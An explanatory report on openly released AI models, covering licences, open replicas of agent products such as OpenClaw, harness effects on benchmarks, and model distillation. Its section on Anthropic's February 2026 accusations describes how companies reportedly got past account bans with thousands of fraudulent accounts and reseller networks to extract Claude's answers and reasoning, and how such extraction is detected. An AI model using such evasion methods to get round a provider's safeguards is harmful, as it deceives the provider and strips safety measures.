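# Releasing powerful AI openly: benefits, competition with commercial assistants, and safety costs

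## What an open release contains

Companies that build AI models can sell access to them, publish them, or do both. A closed model runs only on computers that its developer controls or licenses, and users reach it through an app or a paid connection called an API. An open release puts some of what the developer made online for others to download, run and change. Most open releases are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, or the software that turns a language model into an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or email.

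Open releases vary widely in how much they include. Most developers who publish a model keep back what is needed to make it. A few research groups publish both. Others give away agent software without a model. People call all of these "open", so the word alone is a poor guide to what a user gets.

### Weights, code, data and licence

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly small program that uses them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and later until it follows instructions and completes tasks. To produce an answer, the program splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats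 the process. Everything the model learned in training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights and the program has the whole model and needs nothing more from the developer.

That person can run the model on private machines, so confidential data stays in-house, and can fine-tune it, or train it a little more on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* estimates that it takes hours on one high-end graphics chip, using a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the weights unchanged. A downloaded model also stays available. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working.

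A user can learn very little from a model's weights about how they were produced. A researcher who also has the training data and the training code (the programs and settings that filtered the data and ran the training) can see what the model learned from, check it for bias or copyrighted text and, given enough computing power, repeat the training. AI Central notes that a proper audit or independent reproduction is impossible without the code and data. Most businesses accept this because they only want to run and adapt the model.

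The licence is the legal permission that comes with the files. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, including commercial use, while others carry more conditions. A licence does not technically prevent anyone from breaking its terms, so to enforce it the copyright holder must be able to find violators and be willing to sue them.

### Open-weight and open-source

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer usually doesn't release the training data. Open-source AI is a stricter term. Its best-known definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share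 it.

With ordinary software, these freedoms depend on having the source code, since hardly anyone can edit a finished program without it. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* points out that a model has no equivalent human-written form, so the Initiative had to choose a substitute. It chose the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Releasing only the weights does not meet the definition, even under a permissive licence.

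The most disputed part is the data. A developer can meet the definition by describing all the training data and listing where to obtain whatever is public or for sale, without sharing data that the law forbids it to share. The objection is that someone who has only a description of a million patient records cannot retrain the model on them, so the description is not equivalent to source code. The reply is that a stricter rule would exclude whole fields. A presentation from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, named medical AI as something the definition should allow for. The Initiative's own explanatory page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, asks for more than the text of the definition does, because it lists "all legally shareable data" among the components.

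Many well-known models don't meet even the compromise standard. The OSPO Alliance presentation says that Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, qualify as open-source AI, but that Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite do not. Meta called Llama open source over the Initiative's objections. The label can have legal consequences. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* notes that the European Union's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks.

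### What else a working assistant needs

A model only turns text (and sometimes images) into more text. Someone who pays for an assistant gets several other things with it.

The most important component is the harness, the software around the model that builds its prompts, calls its tools, keeps its memory and handles errors. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug. The harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as "open this file". The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, repeating these steps until the model reports that the job is done. The model retains nothing between calls. The documentation for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a large Chinese open-weight model, instructs developers to pass back each complete earlier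 message, including the model's reasoning, with every call.

The model and the harness are separate parts, and Kimi K3 performed about as well on two coding tests in other harnesses as in Moonshot's own, Kimi Code. On DeepSWE, a programming test, it scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in mini-SWE-agent, a small free harness. On one of Moonshot's in-house tests, it scored 72.9 in Kimi Code and 73.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. There are many good harnesses for coding, so the result may not carry over to email or office work.

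Tools can improve a model's performance substantially. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scores 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them. Web search is especially hard to provide for free, because model weights don't include a current index of the web and someone has to keep paying for one.

An open release does not include the computing capacity needed to run the model, and even the developer can run short of it. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Business customers also usually want a contract with promises about reliability, confidentiality and who pays when something goes wrong, but the K3 licence offers the model "as is", with no warranty and no liability.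 Taboga (2026) notes more generally, in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, that customers often buy an assembled service rather than weights alone.

### Four combinations of model and harness

Either part can be open or closed, which makes four kinds of product. They differ most in who can cut off a user's access.

| Model | Harness | Example | Who can stop a user |
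|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | Claude Code running Claude | Anthropic, or a government acting through it |
| Closed | Open | OpenClaw, a free personal agent, running Claude | Anthropic can withdraw the model, but not the harness |
| Open | Closed | Moonshot's Kimi app running Kimi K3 | Moonshot can close the account, but not withdraw the model |
| Open | Open | mini-SWE-agent running Kimi K3 on a company's own servers | Nobody from a distance; a court or government can forbid the use |

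The developer of a fully closed product can block one user or all of them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Anthropic banning accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Governments can also restrict access through the developer. In 2026 the US government limited Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 one day later.

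A user of the Kimi app also depends on one company, but much less. If Moonshot closes the account or runs out of capacity, the user loses the app's features and stored conversations but can still find the same model elsewhere. On the day the K3 weights came out, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

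When both parts are open and run on the user's own machines, no company can shut the system off. Laws can still restrict organisations that obey them. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a US congressional commission on China recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and national security systems unless independently evaluated safeguards are in place. Such a rule would bind a power company but would do little to stop an anonymous person with a copy of the files.

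### Three hard cases

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. It uses a design called a mixture of experts. Nearly every layer holds 896 alternative blocks, the "experts", and uses 16 of them for each token, so only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep all of them ready. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* calculates that the equally large successor, K3.1 Pro, needs about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold.

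A model that hardly anyone can afford to run still counts as open under the definition, because the test is whether people can get the weights and use them, and plenty of companies and universities can. Everyone else has to rent the model from a host, who can refuse them service or log what they type. Their protection is that they can switch hosts. People can run small models on their own computers. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, runs on a Mac or on a PC with a single graphics card.

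Restrictive licences are harder to classify. The licence that Moonshot AI wrote for K3 lets people use, modify and even sell copies of the model for free, with two commercial conditions:

- A company that sells access to language models, and whose whole group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.
- A product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

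Purely internal use is exempt from both. The $20 million threshold applies to all of a group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

K3 is clearly not open-source AI, because a large host needs Moonshot's permission. The licence also covers weights and code but no training data. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source". One participant in a Hugging Face discussion, *I was here!!! Bemol*, argued that K3 is not even open-weight. That seems too strong, because anyone can still download the model, run it and retrain it. The clause only prevents big hosts from competing with Moonshot without its consent. Still, Moonshot's terms have tightened since July 2025, when Kimi K2 came with only the rule about displaying the name. By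 contrast, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the plain MIT licence, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*.

Anyone can copy and alter OpenClaw's code, but many people ran it on Claude, a closed model, through flat-rate subscriptions. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing this and moved them to pay-as-you-go billing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), some users faced costs up to 50 times higher. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. OpenClaw's code was open and had not changed, but the assistant people built on it depended on a closed model, so it makes sense to apply "open" to each part separately. OpenClaw users could still rewrite the harness around another model, an option that Claude Code's design does not guarantee.

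### From DeepSeek R1 to Amazon Ergo

Until the start of 2025 the best-known open-weight models were Meta's Llama series. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that works through problems in writing before it answers. In mathematics and science it roughly equalled o1, OpenAI's first model of this kind, which had been announced four months earlier. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* credits R1 with setting off a wave of open-weight releases in China. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. By the end of that year Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM had also released open models, but none were as good as the top Chinese ones.

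Meta, meanwhile, was moving the other way. After a poor reception for Llama 4, it launched the closed model Muse Spark in April 2026.

In the summer of 2026 the Chinese releases came close to the best closed models. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held the weights back for about two weeks, until late August, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen controls, and to give selected security partners access first. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training.

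Several American companies then returned to releasing open models. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August and the larger Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and Nvidia and the startup Reflection also published models that autumn. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, around the time the French company Mistral published Large 4. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters.

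On the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Ergo was the strongest American one, and both were some months behind the best closed models. The comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo mostly supports this ranking. K3.1 Pro has the best open-weight score on eight of nine public benchmarks, while Ergo leads on the ninth and on all three of Amazon's in-house tests. Besides Kimi's developer, the main Chinese publishers of open-weight models are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax.

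OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta keep their flagship models closed. Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta announced a stronger family, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping proprietary. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

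## How free versions of proprietary agents are made

A free version of a proprietary agent can copy the agent's harness, its model or both. To copy the harness, developers write new software that does what the product visibly does, usually on top of an existing model. A small team can write a usable harness in days. Copying the model means collecting its answers and training another model on them, which takes far more queries and computing power and often breaks its owner's rules.

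An open replica is a rebuilt harness, free for anyone to use, that reproduces what a proprietary agent product does without using its code.

### The agent loop, step by step

A research agent runs the same loop as the bug-fixing agent described earlier. Suppose a user asks it which European countries tax sugary drinks, and at what rates. The harness sends the question to the model, which produces a tool call, here a web search. The harness runs the search, adds the list of links to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back as the next prompt. The model then produces a call to open the third link. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call.

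The conversation grows with every turn, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window holds 128,000 tokens and each web page adds 8,000, sixteen pages fill it. The harness then has to cut something. It can delete the oldest messages or have the model summarise them and continue from the summary, a method called compaction. The harness's developers also have to choose whether to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it or only the actions it took. These choices affect results a great deal.

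An outsider can rebuild all this because very little of it is secret. The loop is common knowledge. Users can see which tools a product has by watching it browse, open files and run code. They can often follow the order of its steps on the screen, and they can inspect the finished work. Developers can pay to use a model, the most difficult component, through an API or download one for free. The copy only has to produce similar results, even if its code is different, and its makers can check this by giving both systems the same tasks.

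Some things stay hidden, mainly the exact wording of the prompts and any special training the company gave its model for the product. A good programmer can write new prompts and improve them by trial and error, but the training is much harder to replace.

### Open Deep Research

In early February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI disclosed little about the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gave itself 24 hours to build a free version. The team published the result on 4 February and described it in *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025).

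The team tested its agent on GAIA, a set of questions that each take several steps to answer. One question asks which fruits in a 2008 painting also appeared on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner later used as a film prop. To answer it, an agent has to recognise the fruits, identify the ship, find the menu and compare the two lists. On GAIA's validation set, whose answers are public, the free agent scored 55.15% and OpenAI's scored 67.36%. The best earlier open system, Microsoft's Magentic-One, had scored about 46%, and GPT-4 without any harness scored less than 7%.

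The Hugging Face team saved time by taking a text-only web browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, almost unchanged. Most of the improvement over Magentic-One came from having the model write its actions as short programs. In many other harnesses, the model writes each tool call in JSON, a structured text format, one action at a time. A program can run twenty searches in one step, or store an image under a name and use it again four steps later. When the team switched the same agent back to JSON, its score fell 22 points to 33%, a bigger difference than the 12-point gap between the free agent and OpenAI's.

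Two explanations for the remaining gap seem plausible, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Hugging Face suspected that OpenAI had a better browser. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI used its o3 model, which it had trained specifically for web tasks by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, and a day of programming can't reproduce that.

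Hugging Face's 24-hour project produced an open harness, but its 55% result was "powered by o1", a closed OpenAI model, according to the company's announcement. The Decoder wrote that Hugging Face relied on open models, but the team's own post lists switching to open models such as DeepSeek R1 as future work.

It was also less finished than its benchmark score suggests. Several people who tried the public demo waited in long queues and then got an error message because the conversation had exceeded the model's context window. One conversation had reached 419,624 tokens against a limit of 128,000. A commercial product has to handle conversations that long every day, and a benchmark score doesn't measure whether the software can.

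### Open Design

Anthropic released Claude Design, which produces web pages, slides and other visual work from a conversation, on 17 April 2026. Eleven days later, a group called nexu-io published Open Design under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and described it as an alternative to Claude Design. Jimmy Song's *Open Design*, an entry in a directory of AI software, quotes the project's motto, which begins "same loop, same artifact-first mental model". "Artifact-first" means that the conversation centres on a finished object, such as a page or a slide deck, which the user looks at and asks the agent to change.

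The makers were so quick partly because they didn't write a full agent. nexu-io's *OpenDesign* argues that the strongest coding agents are already on people's laptops but lack a layer that turns them into a designer. Open Design provides that layer. According to AI Playbooks' review, *Open Design, open-source alternative to Claude Design* (2026), a small program on the user's computer looks for installed coding agents, starts one in a folder set aside for the project, and gives it tools to read and write files, run commands and fetch web pages. The program also assembles a long prompt at every turn, and the review considers these prompts, rather than the model, to be the product.

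Most of what nexu-io added is therefore written guidance. According to jc-aiwiki (2026), a wiki that summarises the project's own description, by 4 May Open Design came with 31 "skills" (instructions for particular kinds of work) and 72 design systems, which specify things like a brand's colours, fonts and buttons. It could run on any of 15 coding agents. One was Claude Code, so a user could run a free copy of Anthropic's design product on Anthropic's own model and pay Anthropic for using the model.

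About 24,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, within a week of its release. A later copy of the project page, CodeKK's *open-design*, reports 100,000 stars. Starring a project takes little effort and works like a bookmark, so these numbers measure interest, not regular use or quality. Open Design is also a weaker test of copying than Open Deep Research, which was at least tested on the same benchmark as the original.

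Both products have changed since April. Open Design now sells a monthly plan, at $8 for the first month, with credits for more than ten models. Anthropic's *Claude Design* describes a tool that works inside any Claude conversation, imports a company's existing code and design files, and sends finished work to other companies' apps. An outsider can copy the prompts and the loop from a description, but has to negotiate agreements with other companies and keep updating the copy as the original changes.

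### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the best-known free agent, had a different origin. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had founded the software company PSPDFKit, released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. The program runs continuously on the user's own machine. The user sends it messages through WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can manage email and control a web browser.

Anthropic thought the name was too close to Claude and brought a legal challenge, so Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot, after the way a lobster sheds its shell. DEV Community's *OpenClaw Rebrand* dates that change to 27 January 2026 and the final name, OpenClaw, to 30 January. Anthropic did not prompt the second change, according to TechCrunch's *OpenClaw’s AI assistants are now building their own social network*. This time Steinberger had someone research trademarks first and asked OpenAI for permission.

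The project became popular in the same weeks. Fortune (2026) links its popularity to the launch of Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, which filled it with manifestos and discussions of consciousness. DEV Community reported that the project had more than 200,000 GitHub stars. Experts were already warning that such agents make too many mistakes and are vulnerable to malware.

Companies soon began to build on OpenClaw. AI.com, whose founder had paid $70 million for the web address, ran a Super Bowl commercial and described its product as an easy and secure implementation of OpenClaw. Willison (2026) thought the product looked like vaporware because visitors could only reserve a username. On 15 February, Willison added that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer OpenClaw to a new independent foundation. A foundation can keep the project running for everyone who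 builds on it, even though its creator works for a company that sells assistants.

"Replica" doesn't fit OpenClaw well. Open Deep Research and Open Design each reproduce a particular product and name it, but Steinberger did not set out to rebuild a particular company's assistant, and Anthropic challenged the name, not anything the software did. Binns (2026) argued in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that both feel newer than they are. That seems right about the ingredients, since language models, messaging apps and the agent loop already existed, but most new products come from combining known parts into something people suddenly want. With OpenClaw, the copying went mainly the other way, as a company tried to sell a polished version of the free program.

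Like the two replicas, it was built on a model that was already available from somebody else. The model is the difficult part, so one developer could build the rest.

### How much the harness matters

How much copying a harness achieves depends on how much difference the harness makes. The clearest measurements of that difference come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, explains that a player has to explore each game, work out its goal and rules, and plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games, and a player's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

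OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, noted that this took a special test setup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's score of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup. The weights were the same in both runs, so the roughly 30-point difference came from the software around them.

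ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller comparison for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. In the table, "reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts, and the dollar figures are the cost of each run.

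| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

The model performed better at its lowest setting in the better harness than at its highest setting in the standard harness, and the run cost less.

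OpenAI had found the reason that summer, when it investigated why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly at these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness of the time threw away the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also began deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

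These experiments compare a harness with a poor memory and one with a good memory. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness minimal so that it can compare models on equal terms. Outsiders can build a harness with a good memory too, so the results don't mean that OpenAI's is 30 points better than anyone else's. The makers of Strands Agents, a free toolkit for building agents, built one and used it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Their harness, whose code is public, writes the current board and the full history of the game to files. The model searches those files, writes small programs to test its ideas, and saves its next moves in another file. The harness then carries out those moves. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for a model that scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's own test. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Strands used 25 games,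 apparently the public ones, while ARC Prize's main ranking uses games it keeps private. But a difference of 70 points is far too large to come only from the choice of games.

This also helps explain the earlier finding that Kimi K3 scored almost the same on a coding test in Moonshot's harness and in a small free one. Coding agents leave most of their progress in the files they edit, so a simple harness loses little of it. Once a harness preserves what the model needs, further refinements seem to add much less, at least on tests like these. This helps people who make replicas, because the valuable features are few and OpenAI and others describe them publicly.

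A harness can't generally make up for a weak model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the stronger open-weight models on the list, at 5.81%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42%. Better harnesses might raise both scores considerably. In ARC Prize's 2026 contest, where all the winning entries were open source and could run offline, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but its entry was built for the contest and is no use as an office assistant. A free agent that can handle any job without relying on a rented closed model needs a strong open-weight model, and one way to improve such a model is to train it on a stronger model's answers.

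### Training one model on another's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer writes or collects many prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. The developer then fine-tunes the student on these pairs. For each prompt, training adjusts the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's reply more probable. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, and the student can have a completely different design.

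Most developers distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A developer can also distil another company's model by buying access through its API, but receives less information. A model's owner can see the probability assigned to every possible next token, but a customer usually sees only the token selected. Many companies also hide most or all of the model's reasoning.

The replies can be of several kinds. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that went beyond collecting good answers:

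- Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a student the steps as well as the result.
- Others asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that its grades could serve as the reward when another model practised.
- A developer can also have the teacher invent tens of thousands of tasks for a student to practise on.

### Why imitation weakens over long tasks

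A student that imitates its teacher well in a single answer may still do badly as an agent, because small differences add up. Suppose that at each step the student has a probability *e* of doing something the teacher would not have done, and that the steps are independent. The chance that it matches the teacher at one step is 1 − *e*, and the chance that it does so for *T* steps in a row is (1 − *e*)^*T*. So the chance of at least one departure is

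1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*

If the student departs from the teacher at 1% of steps, the chance of at least one departure is about 10% over 10 steps (1 − 0.99^10) and about 63% over 100 steps.

| Steps in the task | *e* = 1% | *e* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

To keep the chance below 10% over 500 steps, the student could depart at no more than about one step in 4,750.

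A student that departs from what the teacher would do may just have found another good way to do the job, but if the departure is a mistake, it can lead to more. The student learns from the teacher's recorded work. If it opens the wrong file, it has few examples to follow because the teacher rarely did the same, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too. In the worst case, the student stays off course after its first departure. With *e* at 0.1%, it would average about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, almost four times as many in a task twice as long.

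Real agents usually do better than this because they get feedback that helps them correct their mistakes. When a program crashes, for example, a model can often use the error message to fix it. Developers can also train the student to recover from mistakes, either by letting it work until it goes wrong and asking the teacher how to continue, or by using reinforcement learning, so that it learns from the results of its own actions as well as from the teacher's. This is why a teacher's grades and invented tasks can be more useful than its answers. The formula is a good argument against copying an agent by imitation alone, but a much weaker one against using imitation as a starting point.

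### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to its post, the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced each account when Anthropic banned it. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

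MiniMax accounted for most of the total, with over 13 million exchanges, mainly about coding and tool use. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Anthropic said that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Its requests included the grading tasks and asked for safe ways to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

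Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible, citing internet addresses, payment patterns, technical details of the requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

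This evidence is detailed, but Anthropic does not publish the records behind it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these companies, and it uses the findings in its post to argue for restrictions it already supported on exporting advanced chips to China.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that. Establishing it would require comparing a model trained with Claude's answers to the same model trained without them, which Anthropic had no way to do. The small figure for DeepSeek is especially hard to interpret, because a few hundred thousand well-chosen examples can make a real difference in fine-tuning but can also be a minor part of a large training programme.

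### Where legitimate distillation ends

Fortune (2026) asked where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" in its post, so it can't be objecting to the technique itself.

Distillation is easy to judge when the teacher model's owner agrees to it, as when a company distils its own models or an open-weight developer allows others to train on its model's outputs. It is also easy to judge when a company uses false identities to open thousands of accounts in a country where the seller doesn't offer the service, because this deceives the seller whatever the company does with the answers.

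A customer who signs up honestly, pays the full price and trains a competing model on the answers, even though the terms of service forbid it, has broken a contract, but it is much less clear whether the customer has stolen anything. Fortune wrote that Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies of violating "corporate law", but in its post Anthropic mentioned only terms of service and regional restrictions. It is also awkward for AI companies to claim ownership of what others learn from their models' outputs, because they trained those models on enormous amounts of text without the writers' permission. This objection somewhat weakens the case against the honest customer, but it doesn't excuse fake accounts.

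Anthropic also argues that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That may well be true, but it doesn't help distinguish illicit from legitimate distillation, because a developer can also leave out safeguards after distilling with permission, or after training a model without distillation.

Even a company with a clear rule may have trouble detecting who has broken it. Anthropic looks for very large volumes of repetitive requests aimed at a narrow set of abilities. Its example is a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But a business that analyses thousands of reports with the same template also sends repetitive requests. Coordination between accounts is much better evidence than the wording of the prompts,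 but a developer using a single, honestly registered account would not produce that evidence.

Companies have therefore also tried to make the outputs less useful for training a student model. Anthropic said it was working on ways to do this without making Claude worse for ordinary customers. Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation with GPT-6.2. Hiding the model's reasoning is another protection. OpenAI's API lets a customer's harness pass the hidden reasoning back to the model but not read it. An outside developer can therefore build a harness with the same memory as OpenAI's own, but can't collect the reasoning and train a student on it.

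## Whether free alternatives undercut well-funded developers

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training models and renting the computers that run them. If people can get something similar for free a few months later, the companies may never earn that money back. This argument has four premises:

1. The free version is a close substitute for the paid one.
2. Competition pushes its price down to roughly the cost of the computing.
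3. Customers switch to it.
4. The original developer then can't earn enough to recover its investment.

Some people in business take the threat seriously. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

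So far, the evidence for the second premise is fairly good. The first and third hold for some customers and some kinds of work, and the evidence for the fourth is weak.

### How close the substitutes are

On benchmarks, the best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it ranked third behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. It came second to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects that end in a spreadsheet, memo or presentation. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average.

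Most customers buy a working service, though, and a model is only one part of it. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, uses the term "complementary assets" for what a seller has besides the model. Some of these, such as computing capacity and contracts, came up earlier. Others build up as people use a product:

- A customer's old conversations and personal settings don't move easily to another provider.
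- A company that uses a coding agent has connected it to its own systems and decided what the agent may touch, and it would have to do this again for a new one.
- The seller has records of how millions of people corrected its model, which it can use to train the next one.

How much these assets matter depends on the customer. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, already has a product, engineers and clients, so it mainly needed a strong model from outside. It used to build on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but in 2026 it trained its own model, Harvey Tenet, on top of Kimi K3. Harvey reports that Tenet gets better results than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Thomson Reuters adapted one of Alibaba's open Qwen models to review documents, a task it previously used Claude for. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026)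 describes both cases.

A downloadable model is much less useful to a hospital that needs a supplier it can hold legally responsible, or to someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant and has never rented a server. A free harness such as OpenClaw gives that subscriber some of what a paid assistant provides, but it still needs access to a model. The first premise is therefore strongest for companies that build their own AI products and weakest for individuals.

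### What the free version costs

An open model is free to download but expensive to run, and most users rent it from a host. Hosts of the same model compete mainly on price, speed and reliability. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, although the correlation was weak (−0.23). Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same ability.

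Prices don't always fall to cost. Other companies can host DeepSeek's models, but Nolan cites a report that DeepSeek's own API business had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, which means running the service cost about 17 cents of every dollar customers paid. Moonshot has more control over its hosts because its licence requires large ones to reach an agreement with it. It was reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from Kimi K3.

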